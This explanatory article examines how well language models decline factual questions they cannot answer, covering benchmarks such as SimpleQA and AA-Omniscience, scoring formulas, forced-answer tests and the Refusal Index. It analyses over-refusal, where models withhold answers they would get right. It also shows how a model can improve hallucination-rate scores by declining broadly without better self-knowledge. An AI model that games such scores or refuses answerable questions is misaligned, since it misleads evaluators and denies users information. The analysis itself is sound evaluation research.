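# How well large language models know when to decline factual questions, and why closed models appear better at it

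## What it means for a model to decline well

A model declines well if it answers the questions it would get right and responds "I don't know" to the rest. A large language model picks up facts as it learns to predict how text continues, using a very large body of text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude relies on those facts when it answers without searching the web. No list exists of the facts a given model has learned. It may have learned the capital of France well and the birth year of a minor composer hardly at all, yet it can write an equally fluent sentence about either.

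Researchers study this ability with short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that much later work reuses. Each has a single answer that does not change with time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A question was included only if two people had independently reached the same answer and at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models was wrong, so the set is hard by design. A grading program, itself a language model, marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, and so does advice to look the matter up. A hedged answer is still marked correct or incorrect. For example, a reply that names the right footballer but adds, with some doubt, that a teammate also scored is marked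 incorrect.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later version of the test, keeps the three grades. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software, and adds a grade for partly correct answers, such as 25 when the reference answer is 24.8. The model has no tools or background text and is told to answer only if it is confident.

Accuracy, in such tests, is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, with declined questions counted as not correct. The abstention rate is the share that it declines. Neither measures whether the model declined the right questions. On SimpleQA in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 1.0 per cent of the questions and got 60.8 per cent wrong. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, declined 75.3 per cent, but its attempted accuracy, the share of correct answers among the questions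 it did answer, was only 20.6 per cent.

A model can also answer few questions correctly and still be fairly good at declining when it doesn't know the answer. In tests by Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 per cent of the questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to 26 per cent of the rest. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39 per cent correctly and gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the rest.

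### Estimate and threshold

Suppose a user asks what year the railway reached Ely, in eastern England. As the model writes its reply, it assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, perhaps 60 per cent to 1845, the right year, and the rest to neighbouring years. That 60 per cent, or a related internal signal, can serve as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. This estimate is usually called confidence, a term that implies nothing about feelings in this literature.

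In the second step, the model decides whether to answer by comparing the estimate with a threshold. It replies "1845" if the threshold is 50 per cent but says it is not sure if the threshold is 75 per cent, even though it holds the same fact with the same confidence in both cases. If the user then insists on an answer, the model will probably still say 1845, which researchers call a forced answer. A refusal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact.

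This picture describes behaviour, and it doesn't require the model to contain a number that represents the threshold. Psychologists describe human and animal decisions under uncertainty in much the same way. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether the description fits language models. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and put them to GPT-4o twice. In the first round, GPT-4o had to choose an option, and its confidence was measured as the probability it gave to that choice, after a statistical correction. The second round added a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o took on 56.6 per cent of the questions. Confidence from the first round predicted these abstentions far better than did the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily related text could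 be retrieved. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

The 77 per cent threshold is specific to the model and the prompt. The second-round instructions urged the model to be cautious and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. Under the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4 per cent of questions.

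To test whether confidence affects the decision to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could alter. They computed the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new ones. The model abstained 66.5 per cent of the time when pushed furthest toward low confidence and 7.0 per cent when pushed furthest toward high confidence. They estimated that about two thirds of the effect came through changed confidence and about a quarter through a change in how the model used confidence to decide whether to answer. Part of the effect may be built into the method, because they had sorted the original questions by the gap between the model's confidence in an answer and its confidence in the option to abstain. Still, the result is hard to explain if models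 decline questions based only on surface features.

GPT-4o did not, however, choose its abstentions well. It got 63.7 per cent right when it had to answer everything, and when it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only to 69.1 per cent. The difference in correct answers between the two conditions suggests that it would have got roughly 60 per cent of the declined questions right. It also had no sharp confidence threshold for abstaining. A ten-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by only about twelve points, so the model gave many shaky answers and withheld many good ones.

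### Calibration, discrimination and threshold

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence. Discrimination is how well its confidence, or its refusals, separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. For confidence, this depends only on the order of the levels, not their values. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100 per cent confidence in every right answer and 99 per cent in every wrong one, and so has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration.

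A model can also be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gets half of its answers right and reports 50 per cent confidence in each, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to decline. Because calibration and discrimination are independent, Kumaran and colleagues could apply a statistical correction to GPT-4o's calibration without affecting its discrimination. The correction rescaled the probabilities to match the results but could not change their order, so discrimination stayed at 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

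The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and a refusal scores zero. Answering with confidence *c* then earns *c* − λ(1 − *c*) points on average, which is above zero only if *c* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above 50 per cent if λ is 1, 75 per cent if λ is 3, and 90 per cent if λ is 9.

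The table shows four invented models under a scoring rule that deducts three points for each mistake. Each would get 50 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all.

| Model | Confidence in its right answers | Confidence in its wrong answers | Threshold | Result | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 75% | 50 right, 50 declined | None |
| B | 100% | 99% | 75% | 50 right, 50 wrong | Calibration |
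| C | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100 declined | Discrimination |
| D | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50 right, 50 wrong | Threshold |

Models B and D would look the same to anyone who saw only their replies. B's confidence scores are misleading, but a simple correction would fix them, while D has excellent scores and does not use them to decide when to decline. Model C is the hard case because its confidence scores lack the necessary information, and no correction or threshold can supply it.

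Real models share much of D's fault. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models in the prompt how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. The models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose, even when they should have declined many of them to maximize their expected score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano averaged −0.69 at penalties of ten points and above, on a score adjusted for the size of the penalty. It would have scored about zero if it had declined whenever its stated confidence fell below the right threshold. The models also greatly overstated their confidence on this exam.

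Raising a model's threshold for answering does not make it better at recognizing what it knows. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, gave models four standing instructions, some more cautious than others. Refusal rates changed a great deal, but a measure of how closely refusals tracked likely errors changed little on average. In their account, declining well means avoiding both overconfidence (answering when the model does not know) and over-refusal (declining a question it would have got right). More caution reduces overconfidence but increases over-refusal.

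### Refusals that have nothing to do with memory

Models also decline requests because a rule forbids them to help. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds matched requests to compare these refusals with those caused by a lack of knowledge. For example, if a user asks how to find the phone number of a person who does not exist, the model should reply that it has no such information. If the person is a real private individual, it should decline on privacy grounds, though the two replies can look almost identical.

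Policy refusals and knowledge refusals partly overlap inside the model. Each kind shifts the model's internal activity away from its state on a similar, harmless question, and in the six models that Son and colleagues examined, the two shifts pointed in broadly the same direction (a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical). A classifier trained to spot policy refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised policy refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy, not far above chance. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could therefore plausibly affect how readily it says "I don't know". The evidence is indirect, though, because many of the "knowledge" requests concerned things that do not exist rather than facts a model had failed to retain.

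Questions with no definite answer are a separate case. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. Nothing the model has memorized can supply the weight, so it should ask. The benchmark also includes questions that rest on a false premise, questions of taste, and questions that science has not settled. Most models coped with the unsettled questions but did poorly on the other kinds, so a model's skill at declining one kind of question is weak evidence that it can decline another.

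Kirichenko and colleagues use "abstention" for any reply that holds back a definite answer, while *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses it for all refusals. The survey's scheme scores a request on whether it has an answer, how confident the model is and whether a reply would respect human values, and the system should abstain if any score falls below the threshold for that score. In the narrow sense, abstention means declining a factual question because the model does not know the answer or is not sure of it, so only the confidence score matters. Tests like SimpleQA come close to isolating this kind of abstention, since every question has an answer, but a model that declined a medical question for policy reasons would get the same "not attempted" grade as one that did not know the answer.

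### Closed and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers, as DeepSeek did for R1 and Alibaba did for its Qwen models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that this lets other people reuse and modify the model. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Claude, only through its developer's product or programming interface. Most of OpenAI's models are also closed, but it has released open-weight models under the name GPT-OSS.

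"Open source" is a looser label. The OECD article *AI openness* points out that a developer can publish or withhold the code, training data, documentation and weights separately, so openness comes in degrees. An open-weight model may have training data that nobody outside the company has seen. The weights matter most for research on refusals because they let outsiders inspect and alter a model's internal activity. Kumaran and colleagues could do this with Gemma but not with GPT-4o, where they had to rely on the answers and probabilities that OpenAI's interface returns.

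*Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, by Ren, Wang and colleagues, was first released in 2023 and revised in 2024 or later. The revised version reports that closed models perceived their knowledge boundary more accurately than publicly available ones. A model's knowledge boundary is the division between the questions it can answer correctly from memory and those it cannot. Later rankings seem consistent with this finding. In December 2026, a closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, holds the top three places, at different settings, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. It is unclear whether closed models are better at telling what they know, or simply know more and decline at a different rate.

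## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and refusals together

A test such as AA-Omniscience counts how many of a model's *N* replies are right (*R*), partly right (*P*), wrong (*W*) and declined (*D*). All the scores in its rankings are calculated from these counts, but each score combines them differently, so models change places from one ranking to the next.

| Score | Formula | How to improve it without learning any facts |
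|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *R* / *N* | Answer everything |
| Abstention rate | *D* / *N* | Neither a high nor a low rate is good in itself |
| Attempted accuracy | *R* / (*R* + *P* + *W*) | Answer only the surest questions |
| F-score | 2*R* / (*N* + *R* + *P* + *W*) | Guess, even when the guess is probably wrong |
| Hallucination rate | *W* / (*W* + *P* + *D*) | Decline everything |
| Net score | 100 × (*R* − *W*) / *N* | Decline everything, if most answers would be wrong |

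Jackson and colleagues report accuracy, hallucination rate and net score. Attempted accuracy and the F-score come from earlier tests, including SimpleQA. The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, a kind of average that stays low if either is low.

Partly right answers have the same effect as refusals in both scores. They earn nothing in the net score, and they count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator. Published results seldom include the number of partly right answers, but it seems to be small. In the two cases where other figures allow an estimate, it is between about 1 and 4 per cent of questions. The calculations below leave these answers out unless they matter.

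### The confidence threshold behind each score

When a right answer earns one point, a refusal nothing and a wrong answer costs λ points, answering pays only if the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). Take the question about the railway at Ely, where the model has 60 per cent confidence in 1845:

- If λ is 0, mistakes are free and the threshold is zero. Answering is worth 0.6 points on average, and even a wild guess would be worth something.
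- If λ is 1, the threshold is 50 per cent. Answering is still worthwhile, but only by 0.2 points.
- If λ is 9, the threshold is 90 per cent. Answering loses three points on average (0.6 minus 3.6), so the model should decline.

The rule depends on the model's stated confidence matching its accuracy. A model that reports 95 per cent confidence but is right only 70 per cent of the time will exceed the 90 per cent threshold and lose an average of two points per answer.

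Setting λ to 0 gives accuracy, and setting it to 1 gives the net score. The same threshold applies to a model's results as a whole, so its average score is above zero only if more than λ/(1 + λ) of the answers it gives are right. On the net score, a model therefore beats one that never answers only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones.

Under the F-score, a model gains by answering when its confidence is above half of its F-score. One more answer, with probability *c* of being right, adds 2*c* on average to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score only if 2*c* is greater than the current score. Because the F-score cannot exceed 100 per cent, this threshold is never above 50 per cent, and it is lowest for the weakest models. A model that can reach an F-score of only 10 per cent should answer whenever its confidence is above 5 per cent.

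Another answer raises attempted accuracy only if it is more likely to be right than the average of those already given. Declining the less certain questions raises that average, so a model scores best by answering only the one or two questions it is surest of.

The next table applies these rules to an invented, perfectly calibrated model. Its confidence is 95 per cent on 20 of 100 questions, 70 per cent on another 20, 40 per cent on another 20, and 10 per cent on the last 40. The rows differ only in the minimum confidence at which the model answers.

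| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | F-score | Hallucination rate | Net score (λ = 1) | Score if λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Surest 20 | 19 | 1 | 19% | 95% | 32% | 1% | 18 | 10 |
| Surest 40 | 33 | 7 | 33% | 83% | 47% | 10% | 26 | −30 |
| Surest 60 | 41 | 19 | 41% | 68% | 51% | 32% | 22 | −130 |
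| All 100 | 45 | 55 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 100% | −10 | −450 |

Accuracy is highest when the model answers every question, the F-score when it answers 60, the net score when it answers 40, and the score with the heavy penalty when it answers 20. The hallucination rate is lowest when it answers none. All five rows describe a model with the same memory, calibration and discrimination, yet the hallucination rate ranges from 0 to 100 per cent. If the second and fourth rows appeared in a ranking under different names, readers would probably conclude that the model in the second row was much better at declining questions it would get wrong.

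Jackson and colleagues tell the models that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong, but not what the penalty for a wrong answer is. This is compatible with almost any confidence threshold for answering. A model that declines to answer when it is 60 per cent confident has followed the instruction, but loses 0.2 points on average. A low net score can therefore result from using a threshold other than the 50 per cent implied by the formula, even if the model's confidence is an excellent guide to whether it is right.

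### What moves the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate is meant to measure how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. But its denominator is the number of questions the model did not get right, which changes as the model learns.

Replacing a wrong answer with a refusal improves a model's hallucination rate more than replacing it with the right answer. Suppose a model fails to answer ten questions correctly, getting five wrong and declining five. Its hallucination rate, the share of those ten that it got wrong, is 50 per cent. If it learns the answer to a question it had declined, the rate rises to 56 per cent (five out of nine). If it instead learns the answer to a question it had got wrong, the rate falls to 44 per cent (four out of nine). If it learns nothing but declines a question it had got wrong, the rate falls to 40 per cent (four out of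 ten).

The net score avoids this defect. On a set of 100 questions, it rises by two points when a right answer replaces a wrong one and by one point when a refusal replaces a wrong one.

Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The way this rate is calculated may be part of the reason. Additional correct answers lower it if they replace wrong guesses and raise it if they replace refusals, so greater knowledge could move the rate either way.

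Hallucination rates can be compared fairly when two models have the same accuracy, because the denominators are then equal. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, and xAI's Grok 4 both answered 39 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly in 2025. Their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 per cent, or about 49 and 39 wrong answers per hundred questions. Grok 4 therefore does better on every score except accuracy, where the two are tied.

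GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku are harder to compare. Haiku's 16 per cent accuracy and 26 per cent hallucination rate imply that, per hundred questions, it gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones, or 38 in total. Since every model in the test attempted at least 42 per cent of the questions, at least three or four of Haiku's answers must have been partly right. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was therefore at most about 39 per cent, while GPT-5's was at most about 44 per cent. Users had no more reason to trust an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5. Haiku's advantage was that it gave far fewer answers, on questions where most of its answers would probably have been wrong.

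### Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3

A new model can be more accurate than an earlier one and still have a higher hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026), the benchmarking company that runs AA-Omniscience, reported in July that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had an accuracy of 46 per cent, up from 33 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, but that the hallucination rate had also risen, from 39 to 51 per cent.

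The number of wrong answers follows from the two published figures. K2.6 failed to answer 67 of every hundred questions correctly, and 39 per cent of those 67, or about 26, were wrong answers rather than refusals. K3 failed to answer 54 correctly, and 51 per cent of those, or about 28, were wrong answers.

| Per 100 questions | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 33 | 46 |
| Wrong | 26 | 28 |
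| Declined | 41 | 26 |
| Attempted accuracy | 56% | 63% |
| F-score | 41% | 53% |
| Hallucination rate | 39% | 51% |
| Net score, as published | +6 | +18 |

K3's answers are more trustworthy than K2.6's, because 63 per cent of them are right, compared with 56 per cent. Leaving out the partly right answers does not explain the improvement. If 4 per cent of each model's replies were partly right, attempted accuracy would still have risen from about 52 to 59 per cent.

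The hallucination rate rose mainly because K3 answered more questions correctly, which shrank the rate's denominator. Even if K3 had given only as many wrong answers as K2.6, the rate would have risen from 39 to 48 per cent. Additional mistakes added only about three more points. Per hundred questions, K3 answered about 14 more than K2.6, with 13 more right answers and one or two more wrong ones. These are net changes, and some individual questions may have gone from wrong to right or from declined to wrong. But it is hard to see how a user who asks questions like those in the test would be worse off with K3.

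A user whose questions are nearly all too hard for either model might be better off with K2.6. When the models lack the answer, K3 gives a wrong one about half the time, compared with two times in five for K2.6. This comparison is rough, because the 54 questions that K3 did not answer correctly are not the same set as the 67 that K2.6 did not, and K3's set may be more likely to draw a guess.

A heavier penalty for mistakes narrows K3's lead. With λ at 9, both models would score about −200 on a scale where a perfect model scores 100. The published figures are too rounded to show which would score higher, but both would score about 200 points below a model that declined every question. Someone for whom one wrong answer outweighs nine right ones would be better off not relying on either model's unaided memory for questions this hard.

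A fall in the hallucination rate is not enough to show that a model has become better at declining when it is uncertain. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026), the rate fell from 65 per cent in Kimi K2.5 to 39 per cent in K2.6, which the company took to indicate "a greater capability to abstain". That may be true, but random refusals would also lower the rate. A model that answers all of a hundred questions and gets 50 right has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent. If it instead declines half the questions at random, it will have about 25 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 50 refusals, and its hallucination rate will be about 33 per cent. Its attempted accuracy will still be about 50 per cent, which shows that its answers are no more reliable than before.

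### Very small models with very low hallucination rates

A model that always declines has a net score of 0 and a hallucination rate of 0 per cent. When Jackson and colleagues published their first results, in 2025, only three of 36 models had net scores above zero, so such a model would have come fourth. They acknowledged the problem but thought it unlikely in practice, since the most reluctant model they tested still attempted 42 per cent of the questions. They also suggested halving the penalty for a wrong answer in a later version. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, and the threshold for answering would drop from 50 to 33 per cent.

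In May 2026 MiniCPM5-1B, an open-weight model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, got a net score of −1, the best in its size class, after declining the vast majority of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). It has one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. By August its hallucination rate was 1 per cent, the lowest in the whole ranking that Jackson and colleagues had started, and the next lowest was 12 per cent.

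The model's accuracy must have been close to zero. Its hallucination rate rounds to 1 per cent, so it gave at most about 1.5 wrong answers per hundred questions. Its net score rounds to −1, so wrong answers outnumbered right ones by at least 0.5 per hundred. It therefore got no more than about 1 per cent of the questions right, and when it did answer, it was right at most 40 per cent of the time. It would have scored about a point higher by refusing every question.

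A user of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, asked whether the 1 per cent was a mistake, since it put a tiny model ahead of the best closed ones. A reply, apparently from OpenBMB, said that most of the questions were beyond a model of this size, that a model could get a low rate by refusing often rather than by knowing the answers, and that the figure had to be read together with the answer rate and accuracy. The group had left the result out of its own description of the model for that reason.

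Artificial Analysis took a kinder view and called abstaining "the more honest posture". This seems fair when MiniCPM5-1B is compared with other models of its size. Those models had net scores between −70 and −89, so they answered at least seven questions in ten wrongly, and a user choosing among models this small would be better off with the one that abstains. But the low hallucination rate isn't evidence that MiniCPM5-1B can tell which facts it knows. A model that knows almost none of the answers can get nearly its best possible score by declining every question, without having to distinguish the few answers it knows from the rest.

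LFM3-1.7B, an open-weight model that the American company Liquid AI released in October 2026, has the third-lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's ranking as of December, at 8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same ranking with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. It gives wrong answers to about 12 questions in a hundred, and about 87 per cent of the answers it gives are right. Its hallucination rate is still roughly 57 per cent, about seven times that of LFM3-1.7B, because the rate divides those 12 wrong answers by only the 21 questions it did not get right.

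Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) compares LFM3 with five other small models on the public portion of AA-Omniscience. The attempted accuracy in the table below is calculated from the company's other figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Attempted accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7.1% | 7.1% | 52% | 0.5 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 8.8% | 46.3% | 17% | −33.2 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 9.1% | 15.6% | 39% | −5.0 |
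| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.8% | 27.9% | 28% | −15.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.2% | 47.4% | 24% | −28.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.7% | 86.4% | 18% | −57.2 |

Of the six models, LFM3-1.7B has the lowest accuracy but the highest net score, and the reverse is true of Qwen3.5-4B. LFM3-1.7B declined about 86 per cent of the questions, so it is of little use as a source of facts, and its net score of 0.5 is almost what it would have earned by declining every question.

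LFM3-1.7B's attempted accuracy, however, was 52 per cent. Random refusals don't change attempted accuracy, so a model that declined at random could reach that figure only if it could answer about half of all the questions correctly. That is implausible for LFM3-1.7B, because Qwen3.5-4B is nearly three times its size, answered almost everything and got less than 16 per cent right. LFM3-1.7B must have been fairly good at declining the questions it would have got wrong. The same reasoning suggests that MiniCPM5-2B, with 39 per cent, was also somewhat selective.

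Scores from separate runs are not directly comparable, however. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested MiniCPM5-2B on the full set of questions, the model attempted 29 per cent of them, got 8 per cent right and had a net score of −12, seven points lower than in Liquid AI's run. The gap was much larger for Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning mode on, which scored −53 in Artificial Analysis's run and −28 in Liquid AI's. Its accuracy differed by only three points, at 16 and 13 per cent respectively. The gap comes from wrong answers, which numbered about 69 per hundred questions in Artificial Analysis's run and 41 in Liquid AI's.

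The choice of questions is probably not the main cause. When Artificial Analysis compared the public and private questions across 86 models in October 2026, the average net scores were within 0.2 points of each other. Differences in the prompt or reasoning settings seem more likely. They evidently had a much larger effect on how often Qwen3.5-9B guessed than on what it could recall.

Attempted accuracy is also limited, because it covers only the questions a model chose to answer. LFM3-1.7B declined 86 of every 100 questions. It may have known none of those answers, or it may have been able to get a dozen of them right, and the figures in the table are consistent with either. To find out, researchers would have to ask the model the declined questions again and require an answer.

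## Testing what a model knew about the questions it declined

Suppose two models, E and F, take the same 100-question test, and each gets 42 right, gets 18 wrong and declines 40. They tie on accuracy, hallucination rate, net score and every other figure that can be calculated from a single run. A researcher then asks each model its 40 declined questions again, this time requiring an answer. E gets 4 right and F gets 24. E had mostly declined questions it could not answer, whereas F could have answered more than half of those it declined.

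A single run cannot show where a model's knowledge ends, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model knew the answer. Once the researcher forces the model to answer the questions it declined, every question falls into one of four cells.

| In the first run | When the model has to answer | Meaning | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | Right | The model was right to answer | 42 | 42 |
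| Answered | Wrong | Overconfidence | 18 | 18 |
| Declined | Right | Over-refusal | 4 | 24 |
| Declined | Wrong | The model was right to decline | 36 | 16 |

F can answer 66 of the questions and E only 46, so F knows more. But E is far better at choosing which questions to decline. Both models are right on 70 per cent of the questions they attempt. When forced to answer the questions they declined, E is right 10 per cent of the time and F 60 per cent. Each model gave 42 right answers. If they had declined 40 questions at random instead, F would still have given about 40 right answers, but E only about 28.

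The two models also need opposite corrections. Both have a net score of 24, but answering every question would raise F's score to 32 and lower E's to −8.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a forced-answer test in which Alibaba's Qwen3-8B behaved much like E. It was right on 53.84 per cent of the questions it chose to answer and on 10.94 per cent of those it had declined. But the model was working from documents returned by a search, so its refusals reflected gaps in those documents as well as in its memory.

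*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) takes another approach, using 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question has two versions, one that includes the right option and one that replaces it with another wrong option. The model may abstain in both, but abstaining is correct only when the right option is missing. This identifies models that pick an answer whatever the options are. It is less informative about a model that abstains when the right option is present, because it doesn't show whether the model would have picked that option if forced to choose.

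### The Refusal Index

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Pan and colleagues condense the four cells into one number, the Refusal Index. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between a model's probability of declining each question and its probability of getting that question wrong. It is 1 if both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to decline questions it would get right. The index measures discrimination because it depends only on the order of the questions.

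A single reply does not reveal these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes through the test. In the first pass, the model may answer or return the word "UNANSWERED". The second pass repeats only the declined questions, with a prompt that forbids refusals, and any remaining refusal counts as wrong. The paper's formal notation treats a refusal as an incorrect output, which would build a link between refusals and errors into the index. The two-pass procedure avoids this by scoring each declined question on the model's forced answer.

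The two passes give the four counts but not the correlation. To estimate the correlation from the counts, Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for how strongly it prompts a refusal and one for how difficult it is for the model. The model declines if the refusal score is above one cut-off and errs if the difficulty score is above another. The counts fix both cut-offs. If a model declined 40 per cent of the questions, for instance, then 40 per cent of the questions must score above the refusal cut-off.

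How closely the two scores rise and fall together is still unknown. Pan and colleagues assume that they move together as they would in a bivariate normal distribution, where a plot of one score against the other forms an oval cloud that narrows as the correlation grows. This assumption, called a Gaussian copula, covers only how the two quantities move together, so the probabilities themselves can be spread over the questions in any way. A program then finds the hidden correlation ρ that best reproduces the four counts, and the formula (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2) converts it to a rank correlation.

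With 40 per cent of questions declined and 54 per cent wrong, model E would have about 22 questions in the "declined and wrong" cell if its refusals were unrelated to its errors. It actually has 36, which requires a hidden correlation of about 0.83 and gives a Refusal Index of 0.82. Model F would have about 14 questions in that cell by chance and actually has 16, and its index is 0.16.

### What refusals cost in right answers

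The index also determines how many right answers a model loses as it declines more questions. Its accuracy falls from the share of questions it can answer, when it declines none, to zero, when it declines them all. If it declines at random, accuracy falls in a straight line as the abstention rate rises. If it tends to decline questions it would get wrong, the curve lies above that line. Pan and colleagues prove that, under their copula, a higher index raises the curve at every abstention rate between the two extremes.

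The table applies their formula to a model that could answer half of 100 questions and declines 50 of them.

| Refusal Index | Right answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random refusals) | 25 | 25 |
| 0.12 | 27 | 23 |
| 0.34 | 31 | 19 |
| 0.52 | 34 | 16 |
| 0.82 | 41 | 9 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |

The sixteen models that Pan and colleagues tested on SimpleQA had indexes from 0.12 to 0.52, with an average of 0.34. By this calculation, even the best of them would gain only nine of a possible 25 right answers over refusing at random.

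Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reach a similar conclusion from confidence scores. They simulated a model that gets 25 per cent of its answers wrong and declines questions when its confidence is low. They measured its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance). At a discrimination of 0.71, reducing the error rate to 5 per cent meant withholding 52 per cent of its right answers. At 0.85 the loss was about 28 per cent, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. Most of the published values they found for realistic factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85. They suspect that this limit is hard to overcome, and that most progress on factual tests has come from models storing more facts, not from better recognising which facts they lack.

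### Sixteen models on SimpleQA

Pan and colleagues tested whether the index is stable by using their four instructions, which varied in caution. Each came with ten worked examples, zero to six of which gave "UNANSWERED" as the reply. For five open-weight models, they compared the runs with the most and the fewest refusals. Relative to the size of each score, attempted accuracy rose by 0.49 on average and the F-score fell by 0.54, while the Refusal Index rose by only 0.07.

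That last average makes the index look slightly steadier than it is, because rises in some models cancelled falls in others. The average absolute change was 0.18, and for Gemma 3 12B it was 0.42. The index is still much steadier than the other scores.

Pan and colleagues also compared the index with a measure that required asking each question 100 times. They recorded how often the model declined each question and calculated how well that frequency separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the index, higher than with any other score they tried.

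The paper's appendix lists the SimpleQA results for each model. Qwen3-32B appears twice, with and without a reasoning phase before the answer.

| Model | Access | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Attempted accuracy | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 9% | 85% | 58% | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.60) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Closed | 2% | 93% | 37% | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.63) |
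| Qwen2.5-72B | Open-weight | 5% | 74% | 20% | 0.49 (0.45 to 0.53) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Open-weight | 16% | 50% | 32% | 0.42 (0.36 to 0.49) |
| Mistral Large | Open-weight | 19% | 43% | 34% | 0.39 (0.35 to 0.42) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | 3% | 84% | 21% | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.47) |
| Qwen3-32B | Open-weight | 3% | 68% | 12% | 0.34 (0.28 to 0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | Open-weight | 4% | 71% | 14% | 0.34 (0.29 to 0.39) |
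| Qwen3-235B | Open-weight | 38% | 36% | 59% | 0.33 (0.30 to 0.37) |
| GLM-4.5 | Open-weight | 6% | 79% | 31% | 0.30 (0.22 to 0.37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 19% | 42% | 32% | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 34% | 6% | 36% | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Closed | 13% | 31% | 19% | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.34) |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open-weight | 5% | 16% | 6% | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.19) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Open-weight | 5% | 71% | 17% | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) |
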